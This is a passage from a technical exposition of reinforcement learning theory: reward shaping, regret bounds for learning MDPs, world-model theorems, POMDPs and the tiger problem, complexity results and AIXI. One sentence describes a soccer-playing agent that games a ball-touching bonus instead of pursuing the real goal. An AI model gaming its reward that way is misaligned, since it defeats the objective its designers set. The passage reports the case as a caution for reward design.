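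Comparisons on the recorded states miss this kind of benefit. An owner who starts with a healthy stock and harvests every year for 100 years earns 10 in the first year and 2 in each of the other 99, for an undiscounted total of 208. The recorded states are one healthy year followed by 99 depleted ones. Harvesting earned more than the alternative would have in every year, 10 against 4 in the healthy year and 2 against 0 in the depleted years, so the external regret is zero.

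On the same record, the policy of light catches and rest scores only 4. If the owner had followed it from the start, it would have earned 400, so the policy regret is 192. The first harvest led to all 99 depleted years.

A designer can make good long-term choices attractive in the short term by adding a bonus to each reward. Careless bonuses cause trouble. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over without trying to win. One kind of bonus is safe. For any function Φ of the state, the designer can add

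γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over time these bonuses cancel, as the growth factors did in the proof for the universal portfolio, and leave only a constant that depends on the starting state. The ranking of policies from that state doesn't change.

If Φ is the optimal value function V*, even a myopic owner makes the right choices. The expected adjusted reward is then 0 for a light catch or a rest, about −0.5 for harvesting a healthy stock and about −1.3 for harvesting a depleted one. But a designer who knows V* has already solved the problem.

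### Simpler models as special cases

A bandit is an MDP with one state. Every action leads back to that state, so the future term in the Bellman equation is the same for all of them. The best action is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, and its value is that reward divided by 1 − γ.

That assumes the gambler knows what the levers pay. If not, the state can be what the gambler knows about them, which Murphy calls a belief state. Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, and another pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. A myopic gambler picks the first lever, because the second pays only 0.5 on average. With γ = 0.9, the first lever is worth 6 in total. Trying the second is worth 10 if it is good. If it is bad, the gambler switches and still gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7, so the gambler should try the second lever first, because they can keep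 pulling it if it pays.

In a contextual bandit, such as the clinic that chooses treatments from patients' records, the state changes but the next one is independent of both the current state and the action. Portfolio selection without price impact is slightly more general, because today's market may influence tomorrow's. The investor's action still has no effect on the market's state, so

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s)

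For an investor who maximises expected log wealth, the future term in the Bellman equation is again the same for every action, so the myopic choice is optimal. Unlike Cover's guarantee, this version of portfolio selection needs a list of market states and their probabilities.

If the fish stock depended only on the weather, the fishery would be a passive environment too, and harvesting every year would be optimal. Conversely, commissions and the lasting effect of trades on prices make the investor's problem a full MDP.

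The game against tit-for-tat is an MDP with two states, one for each previous move by the learner. Much as in the fishery, a learner who has just cooperated can defect for 5 points now and face defection in the next round, or cooperate for 3 points and keep the opponent cooperating. With γ = 0.9, always cooperating is worth 30 from the start of the game and always defecting is worth 14. Even a learner who has just defected should go back to cooperating, which is worth 27, compared with 10 for continuing to defect.

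### What the model still assumes

The designer has to list the states in advance. Two are enough for the owner's simple problem, but the number grows quickly with detail. Ten species of fish, each at one of ten population levels, give ten billion combinations, and value iteration has to update all of them each round. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Software can replace the table of values with an approximate formula, but someone still has to decide what the state should describe.

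An MDP also requires the agent to see the state. A real fishery owner sees the catch but not the fish left in the water, and a poor catch may mean a depleted stock or just bad luck.

The transition probabilities must stay fixed. Value iteration also requires them as inputs, so an agent that doesn't know them must learn from experience. Small errors in these probabilities can change the best policy. If a rested stock recovers with a probability above 5/9 instead of 1/2, harvesting a healthy stock becomes better than taking a light catch. If the probability falls below 1/9, resting a depleted stock is no longer worthwhile. A warming sea could push the true probability past either threshold while the owner keeps using the old model.

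Finally, a single number per step, the reward, has to express everything the agent is supposed to achieve. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of this number can capture any goal. The numbers have no meaning on their own, since multiplying all the fishery's rewards by ten would not change any decision. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they represent.

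Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies. They asked whether some reward function that depends only on the latest step makes exactly those policies optimal. For some combinations of task and environment, no such function exists. In one example, an agent has to choose different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. Another example is telling a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, whichever it picks. The paper gives an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists. It also proves that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments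 without any one function working in all of them, which matters for general-purpose agents.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied that goals should rank what happens, not policies. They proved that a reward of this kind, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent a goal exactly when the goal's preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The fifth is that adding the same event before two possible futures can weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. The two-state task breaks this condition because the better second action depends on the first. Recording the first action in the state removes the difficulty. Whether a reward can represent a goal therefore depends largely on the state, which has to include everything in the past that the goal refers to.

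A larger state doesn't help when the goal allows no trade-offs. Suppose the owner wants to avoid a permanent collapse of the stock above all else. If a collapse gives a reward of −1,000,000, an agent will still accept up to a six-in-a-million increase in the risk of collapse to gain 6 more in reward. A larger penalty lowers the risk it will accept, but never to zero. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such goals violate continuity, one of the standard conditions, and need a reward with two components. The agent first compares policies by their risk of collapse, and considers the catch only when the risks are exactly equal.

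## Learning an unknown Markov decision process

The fishery owner knew the transition probabilities and could therefore calculate the best policy. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities has to estimate them from experience, and it gets data only about the states it visits. A gambler can pull any lever next, but an agent in an MDP must reach a distant state before it can test an action there, so it has to plan in order to explore.

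### The combination lock

A standard example is a chain of states that works like a combination lock. The agent starts at position 0, and the lock opens at position 20. At each position before that, one of two actions moves the agent forward one place and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action varies by position. The agent can see its position. Each time it opens the lock, it earns a reward of 1 and returns to the start. All other rewards are 0.

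An agent that acts at random makes 20 correct choices in a row with probability 1/2²⁰. It needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million steps. Until the first success every reward is zero, so an agent that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from. A reward of 0.01 for returning to the start would make the problem worse, because an agent that settled for the best reward it had seen would keep returning there forever.

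An agent that records where each action leads and heads for the nearest untried action opens the lock in at most 21 attempts, because each failed attempt eliminates one of the 20 wrong actions. This takes at most 230 steps, most of them spent walking back to the furthest position reached so far. An extra link adds at most one attempt for this agent but doubles the random agent's time.

The systematic agent relies on knowing that an action always has the same result. If results are partly random, one trial isn't enough, and the agent also has to decide how often to repeat each action.

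### Diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around an MDP by its diameter D. This is the longest expected travel time between any two states, when the agent uses the fastest policy for each trip:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E(steps from s to s′ under π)

An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. The fishery has a diameter of 2, because a depleted stock needs two years of rest on average to recover. The lock has a diameter of 20. A small number of states doesn't guarantee a small diameter. If the correct action worked only half the time and otherwise sent the agent back to the start, the lock's diameter would be about 2.1 million, even for an agent that knew the combination.

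Let ρ* be the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn. In a communicating MDP, ρ* is the same from every starting state. Jaksch and colleagues define regret after T steps as Tρ* minus the agent's total reward. The benchmark policy earns its rewards in the states it would have reached, so this measure resembles policy regret rather than external regret. In the fishery, ρ* is 4, and the constant harvester's regret over 100 years is again 192.

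### Optimism under uncertainty

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable model that fits its data were true. The UCRL2 algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues applies this principle to MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent knows the numbers of states and actions, S and A, but not the diameter. It works in episodes of varying length:

1. Estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state.
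2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N trials. Every MDP within the margins counts as plausible.
3. Find the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is close to optimal in it. A version of value iteration does both at once by treating the choice of model as part of the choice of action.
4. Follow this policy until some action in some state has as many trials in this episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then return to step 1.

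When the agent has tried an action only a few times, some plausible model predicts that the action leads straight to a high reward, so the agent heads for it, even if it must cross many other states to get there. The agent then either earns the reward or collects data that shrink the margin of error, and in the second case it stops going.

Step 4 keeps policy changes rare, because the number of trials of each action in each state can double only about log₂ T times. In a million steps on the lock, UCRL2 uses fewer than 900 policies. Frequent changes would lower the agent's total reward, because it may need up to D steps to reach the states where a new policy does better.

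With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ))

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For large enough S, A, D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some MDP of that size and diameter.

In a bandit with N levers, the best possible regret is of order √(NT). In an MDP, the SA state-action pairs take the place of the levers, and the lower bound on regret has an extra factor of D under the square root. The extra factor arises because an agent that tries a bad action may need D steps to get back to a good state, whereas a gambler who tries a bad lever loses only one round.

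The guarantee is weak for small problems. With δ = 0.05, it does not rule out zero reward on the 20-link lock until about 6 trillion steps, long after a random agent would have opened it. But the number of steps it requires grows more slowly with the number of links than the number random play needs. With 60 links, random play needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps, roughly 500 times as many as the guarantee requires.

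### Closing the gap between the bounds

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound for UCRL2 exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS). *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrows this gap by using margins of error that are smaller when outcomes vary less. The new bound is of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. In the lock, Γ is 1, so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate. When any state can follow any other, the bounds still differ by a factor of √S.

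*REGAL* (2012) replaced the diameter with a smaller number, the span, which is the largest difference that the starting state makes to an optimal policy's total reward in the long run. A fishery owner who starts with a depleted stock waits two years on average and so loses 8 compared with one who starts with a healthy stock. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, that is a span of 0.8, compared with a diameter of 2. The gap between span and diameter is much greater in an MDP with a hard-to-reach region that has nothing of value in it, because the region increases the diameter but need not affect the span.

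Jaksch and colleagues point out that REGAL needs an upper bound on the span in advance to get its best guarantee. Boone and Zhang (2024) removed this requirement in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, which presents the first computationally practical algorithm with regret of order √(span·SAT), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

If the environment resets every H steps, the optimal rate is √(HSAT), according to Murphy. The episode length H replaces the diameter because a mistake can reduce reward only until the episode ends.

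All these rates describe the worst MDP of a given size. In a fixed MDP, regret can eventually grow only as fast as ln T. Jaksch and colleagues show this for UCRL2, with a leading term of order D²S²A·ln(T)/g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) proves an upper bound on the smallest possible constant in front of ln T. The bound grows with D³, but the paper conjectures that D² would be enough.

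### An expert algorithm in every state

UCRL2 assumes that the MDP stays the same. If it changes only occasionally, the agent can restart the algorithm on a schedule, and Jaksch and colleagues prove that regret then grows as T^(2/3) for a fixed number of changes. If the rewards change at every step, restarting doesn't help, and online learning methods become useful again.

*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who decides how much stock to order. The manager can model demand, and so knows how an order affects later stock levels, but prices and storage costs change unpredictably. In the paper's general model, the transition probabilities are fixed and known, while the rewards may follow any sequence. After each step, the agent learns what every action in every state would have earned. It tries to do as well as the best fixed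 policy.

Even-Dar and colleagues run a separate expert algorithm, such as exponential weights, in every state, with that state's available actions as the experts. This avoids treating each policy as an expert, which would be impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Immediate rewards omit an action's later effects, so the agent scores each action by Q(s, a), the total extra reward, relative to the current policy's long-run average, from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.

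These local scores are enough because of an identity. If ρ(π) is the long-run average reward of policy π, then for any other policy π′,

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = average of Q(s, π′(s)) − Q(s, π(s)) over the states that π′ visits

Here Q is the score under π. A fixed policy can therefore beat the agent only by choosing actions with higher scores in the states it visits. The expert algorithm in each state limits how much any one action can gain over time, and this limits the fixed policy's total advantage.

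This calculation uses long-run averages, but the agent's current state also reflects its earlier policies. Even-Dar and colleagues deal with this by assuming a mixing time τ. Whatever policy the agent follows, the influence of its starting state must shrink by a factor of at least e^(−1/τ) per step. Exponential weights also change slowly, so the agent spends its time in nearly the same states as if it had always used its current policy. Its average reward then falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

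4τ²√(ln A/T) + √(3τ·ln A/T) + 4τ/T

With rewards between 0 and 1, τ = 5, two actions and a million steps, the bound is about 0.087 per step. It does not depend on the number of states.

The mixing assumption is stronger than a finite diameter, which requires only that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Mixing requires that the starting state eventually stops affecting where the agent is likely to be, whatever policy it follows. The fishery fails this requirement because an owner who takes light catches from a healthy stock and harvests a depleted one never leaves the starting state.

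Several papers relax other parts of the model but keep this assumption. In *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, Neu and György let the agent see only the rewards it receives, and prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) up to a logarithmic factor. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) lets the transition probabilities change too, but leaves open whether any computationally efficient algorithm can make regret per step shrink towards zero.

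If an opponent chooses the rewards in response to the agent's past actions, regret can grow in proportion to T. But in *A Summary of Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2024) found that the method of Even-Dar and colleagues has policy regret of order √T if the opponent itself uses an algorithm with low external regret.

### Online control and fading effects

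Online control uses the same approach for physical systems such as heating and aircraft. Suppose xₜ is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

where uₜ is the heating and wₜ is a disturbance, such as an open door. The disturbances and the cost of being too hot or cold may follow any pattern. The system is stable because the effect of each action shrinks by a tenth per step, and after 50 steps only about half a per cent remains. The current cost therefore depends almost entirely on recent actions, much as it does with an adversary whose memory is bounded. An agent that knows the equation can calculate what other control rules would have cost over the same period, and shift gradually towards the better ones. For suitable costs this gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the coefficient were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the effect of an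 early mistake would grow until some later action corrected it.

Under bounded memory, mixing or stability, the effects of old actions fade on their own. In a communicating MDP they may persist, but the agent can reverse them in about D steps on average. The regret bounds grow as the fading or reversal slows, and none of these guarantees covers an action with permanent consequences. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that if some states may be unreachable and the agent has no prior knowledge of the span, no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret in general.

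### Competent agents and world models

An agent that has learned the transition probabilities can plan for any new reward without further experience. Whether an agent needs them is less obvious. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain a model of the dynamics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation of it.

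Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is a communicating MDP with no rewards, finitely many states that the agent can see, and fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

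The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a rested fish stock recovers. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Take a light catch first, then rest a depleted stock 20 times and see at most r recoveries.
- Harvest first, then rest a depleted stock 20 times and see more than r recoveries.

The first action commits the agent to one alternative. If the true probability is 1/2, a competent agent harvests first when r is 5 and takes a light catch first when r is 15. The observer raises r from 0 to 20 and notes where the first action changes. For an optimal agent, this happens at r = 10, which suggests a probability of about 10/20. The observer needs only the agent's choices to make this estimate.

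For a transition with true probability P, the estimate differs from P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 181 must therefore have the recovery probability right to within 1/18. That is just enough to distinguish 1/2 from 5/9, the value above which the owner should harvest a healthy stock. But for a transition with a probability of 1 per cent, the same agent's error can be as large as 1.1 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

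The result does not hold for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Resting a depleted stock is the best way to get a healthy one next year whether it works 10 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer any limits on the probabilities from even an optimal myopic policy.

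They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the extracted model's error. The model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a similar bound that requires only good average performance on the test goals and also covers agents that act partly at random.

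The main objection is to the assumption of uniform competence. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents are good at some goals and bad at others, and that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed that rate on some deeper goal. The restriction to the current state matters because an agent without memory can't track which subgoals it has completed. But the result still shows that competence at every depth is a very strong requirement.

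Lu and colleagues instead check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a transition that passes, their error bound shrinks as 1/n when δ is close to zero, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. Their test needs the transition's true probability as an input, so it cannot be used by itself to discover an unknown environment, only to confirm that an agent understands a known one.

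Another objection concerns what the test goals measure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the state. In the proof, the agent needs skill only for its first action, which chooses a bet. After that it can act optimally by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit and a random walk eventually reaches every state. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's choices contain the probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to navigate. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if goals rewarded speed, or if they referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state. In the second case, an agent that sees the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

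## Hidden states and dependence on the whole history

An agent that can't see the state can often infer much about it from its past actions and observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra illustrate this in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998) with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west, and a robot that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares, moves east twice and never sees the goal. It is then in the easternmost square with probability 0.74, so it should turn back. A robot that considered only its current observation would have to act the same way in all three squares, even though the goal is east of two of them and west of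 the other.

### Belief states

A POMDP has the five parts of an MDP and two more:

- a set of possible observations
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), which give the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The agent's belief state b gives the probability b(s) that the current state is s, given the history. After each step, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It first allows for the effect of its action a. The probability that this action has led to state s′ is

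Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The agent then observes o. The probability of reaching s′ and also observing o is this sum times O(o | s′, a). Dividing by the total probability of o gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

In the corridor, the robot starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square. One move east changes the probabilities of the four squares to 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot doesn't see the goal, which is on the third square, so that square's probability becomes 0. Dividing the others by their total, 0.67, gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

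Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that follows, so the agent can forget the history and keep only the belief. Remembering just the most likely state would not be enough, because an agent that is unsure where it is may need to look for a landmark before doing anything else.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

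With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right door is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After a second growl from the left, the probability is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right door is worth about +6.7. Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so the agent only has to remember how many more it has heard from one side than from the other. The table compares agents that wait for leads of different sizes before opening a door.

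| Lead before opening | Chance of choosing the safe door | Average value of opening | Average times listened | Average total per door opened | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

An agent that will open only one door should listen until it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other. If the game continues after a door is opened, time spent listening delays the next reward, so a lead of two growls earns more per step. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two was also optimal with discounted rewards. When they reduced the reliability of the growls to 65 per cent, the agent needed a lead of five.

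Listening never brings a positive reward and doesn't move the tiger, so its only benefit is a better choice later. If the agent could also do nothing for a reward of 0, a myopic agent would do nothing forever, since 0 is better than the −1 for listening or the expected −45 for opening a door without knowing where the tiger is.

Cover's investor never has a reason to give up reward for information in this way, because the day's prices become known whatever the investor holds. A POMDP can represent this trade-off without a separate category of information-gathering actions, because the observation probabilities O(o | s′, a) can depend on the action.

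### Planning over beliefs

A POMDP becomes an MDP if the belief is treated as the state. The reward for action a is then the average Σ b(s)R(s, a), and the next belief depends on which observation arrives. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the agent does not earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state, because its beliefs come from a correct model and so match the true probabilities. If the model is wrong, the agent can expect reward that it will not get. An agent that assumes growls are 85 per cent reliable, when they are really 65 per cent reliable, expects to earn 6.7 by opening a door after two matching growls, but it actually earns −14.7 on average.

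Even with a correct model, planning is much harder than in an ordinary MDP. The tiger problem has two states but infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. A planner could round each probability to the nearest tenth, which leaves 11 beliefs for two states and about 20 million for 20 states.

The alternative is to compare complete plans that specify what to do after each possible observation. The tiger problem has 27 such plans for two steps, about 14 million for four, and more than 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten. Most plans are never the best choice, and good algorithms discard them early. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are ever best. But Kaelbling and colleagues reported in 1998 that even their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

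### What the hardness results imply

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy for a known POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, whereas an MDP with a visible state can be solved in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent would most likely still need too much time or memory to carry out an optimal policy.

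In general, a slightly worse policy is not much easier to find than the best one. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites proofs that getting within a fixed distance of the best value is also PSPACE-hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* reaches a similar conclusion for policies that earn at least a fixed fraction of the best value.

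These theorems concern worst cases. They make it unlikely that any algorithm is both fast and guaranteed to do well on every POMDP, but an approximate agent may still do well on most of the problems it meets. A designer can test whether a specialised system does so, but not whether a general-purpose agent does, and the theorems make it unlikely that a general guarantee could replace those tests.

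Golowich and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP with discounted rewards, whether some policy's value reaches a given threshold. This matters little to an agent that only needs a nearly optimal policy, because it can get as close as it likes to the best discounted value by planning over a long enough finite horizon. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001. But closer and closer approximations may never settle whether the best value reaches the threshold exactly, which is the undecidable part.

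Goals without discounting or deadlines cause more trouble. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station eventually. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the station with probability 1, although this may take exponential time. No algorithm can approximate the highest achievable probability in every POMDP, so even if the robot has a good policy, there is no general way to find out how much better another one would be. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists both results and proves that approximation becomes possible, again in exponential time, if every visit to a state has some chance of revealing that state to the agent.

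### Informative observations

An agent that doesn't know the POMDP also has to learn it. This is hardest in a version of the 20-link combination lock where the agent can't see its position. An agent that sees its position needs at most 21 attempts. An agent that can't see it learns only at the end of each attempt whether all 20 choices were right, so it has to try whole sequences. With 1,048,576 possible sequences, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

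*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by assuming that different probability distributions over the hidden states always produce different distributions of observations. A number α measures how clearly the observation distributions differ. For the tiger's growls, α is 0.7 at 85 per cent reliability, 0.3 at 65 per cent, and 0 at 50 per cent, when listening is useless. For any α above 0, the number of episodes the agent needs grows only polynomially with 1/α, the length of an episode, and the numbers of states, actions and observations.

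Their algorithm is optimistic in the same way as Arora's for partially observable games. If there are more hidden states than observations, a single observation can't distinguish all the states, so the agent needs several in a row. With A actions and sequences of m observations, the number of episodes the agent needs can grow roughly as Aᵐ. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

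The agent can sometimes create informative observations itself. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure the hidden state. If the reward depends only on the visible part of the state, the ability to measure is enough to keep the number of episodes polynomial.

These results limit how much experience the agent needs, but the computation may still take exponential time. Golowich and colleagues found a faster planning method for known POMDPs. It requires that when two beliefs differ by some amount, the resulting distributions of observations differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of that amount (γ here is not the discount factor). A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random one otherwise has γ = 1/2. Under this condition, two agents that start with different beliefs but see the same observations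 soon come to agree on average, so the planner can use only a short window of recent actions and observations. Its running time is quasipolynomial, growing like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces this condition with a weaker one that is also easier to check. The new condition requires a rule that guesses the state from the current observation alone and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 1/2, at least one of the last ten guesses is right with probability above 0.999. The agent doesn't know which guesses were right, so it tracks how likely each one is to be the latest correct guess. This gives a compact approximation of its belief, even if the belief depends on the distant past.

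Random guessing among S states achieves ρ = 1/S, so the condition helps only when ρ is well above zero. The hidden lock has two possible states at each step, "all correct so far" and "already wrong", so a random guess is right half the time. An agent that knows the combination can therefore plan easily, but learning the combination still takes hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Most guarantees for learning a POMDP also assume that the agent can start again after each episode. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, show how accurately an agent can estimate the transition and observation probabilities from a single uninterrupted run. They assume that the agent keeps trying every action and returning to every hidden state, so the result doesn't hold if the agent can get trapped in some of the states.

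Golowich and colleagues defend conditions on observations by pointing out that designers can often add better sensors but usually cannot control how the world changes. This is a good argument for a robot in a known building, but nobody can say in advance what a general-purpose agent's sensors will have to distinguish.

### Treating the whole history as the state

A simple reply to all these difficulties is that any environment becomes an MDP if the state is defined as the whole history hₜ. The next state is hₜ with the latest action, observation and reward added, and its probability is ν(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ). This state omits nothing relevant because it includes every past action, observation and reward.

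Treating the full history as the state does give an MDP, and the Bellman equation still holds. But full histories never recur, so the learning guarantees for MDPs are no longer useful. UCRL2, for example, has no repeated trials to learn from. Its regret bound is proportional to the number of states, and after T steps the agent has been in T different states, so the bound is larger than T, the maximum possible regret. The diameter is also infinite, because the agent can never return to a shorter history.

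Resets help only a little. A chess program starts every game from the same position but rarely goes through the same sequence of 40 moves twice.

An agent that treats its whole history as the state could reasonably learn from similar histories instead of identical ones, but it would need a rule for deciding which histories are similar. Such a rule would let the agent apply past experience to its current situation, as recurring states do in an ordinary MDP. Calling the history a state does not provide that rule. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that people cope with never being able to revisit their past by ignoring most of what they experience and planning with simplified models.

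### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that works with full histories and still has a way to learn from them. It considers every environment ν that a computer program can describe and gives each a starting weight of

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed general-purpose computer. An environment with a 110-bit program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one with a 100-bit program. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, notes that this combines two old principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Ockham's preference for simple ones.

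AIXI predicts the next observation and reward with a weighted average, or mixture, of all these environments:

ξ(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ w(ν | hₜ) ν(oₜ, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over all environments ν, and w(ν | hₜ) is the weight of ν after history hₜ. At each step, AIXI multiplies the weight of ν by the probability that ν gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. If the 110-bit environment predicts every result with certainty and the 100-bit one gives each result a probability of 1/2, their weights are equal after ten steps, and the longer program has more weight from then on.

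This is the same belief update, except that the hidden quantity is the environment itself. It also resembles the universal portfolio, which gives more money to the imaginary managers who have done well, and it has a similar guarantee. If the true environment has a 100-bit program, the log probability that AIXI gives to the observed results is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69, below the log probability under the true environment. This bound holds however long the run, even if no state ever recurs.

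AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to a horizon m:

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜ,rₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘ,rₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(oₜrₜ … oₘrₘ | hₜ, aₜ … aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ(oₜrₜ … oₘrₘ | hₜ, aₜ … aₘ) is the probability of one possible future, given the actions. It is the product of the mixture's predictions for each step.
- (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future.
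- Each Σ adds up the results for every observation and reward that could come next, weighted by their probabilities.
- Each max picks the best action at a later step. It stands to the right of the earlier sums, so this action can depend on what AIXI has observed by then.
- argmax gives the action with the highest total, which AIXI takes now. At the next step it repeats the whole calculation with a longer history.

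Because AIXI's later choices depend on earlier observations, it can act just to gain information, as the agent in the tiger problem does.

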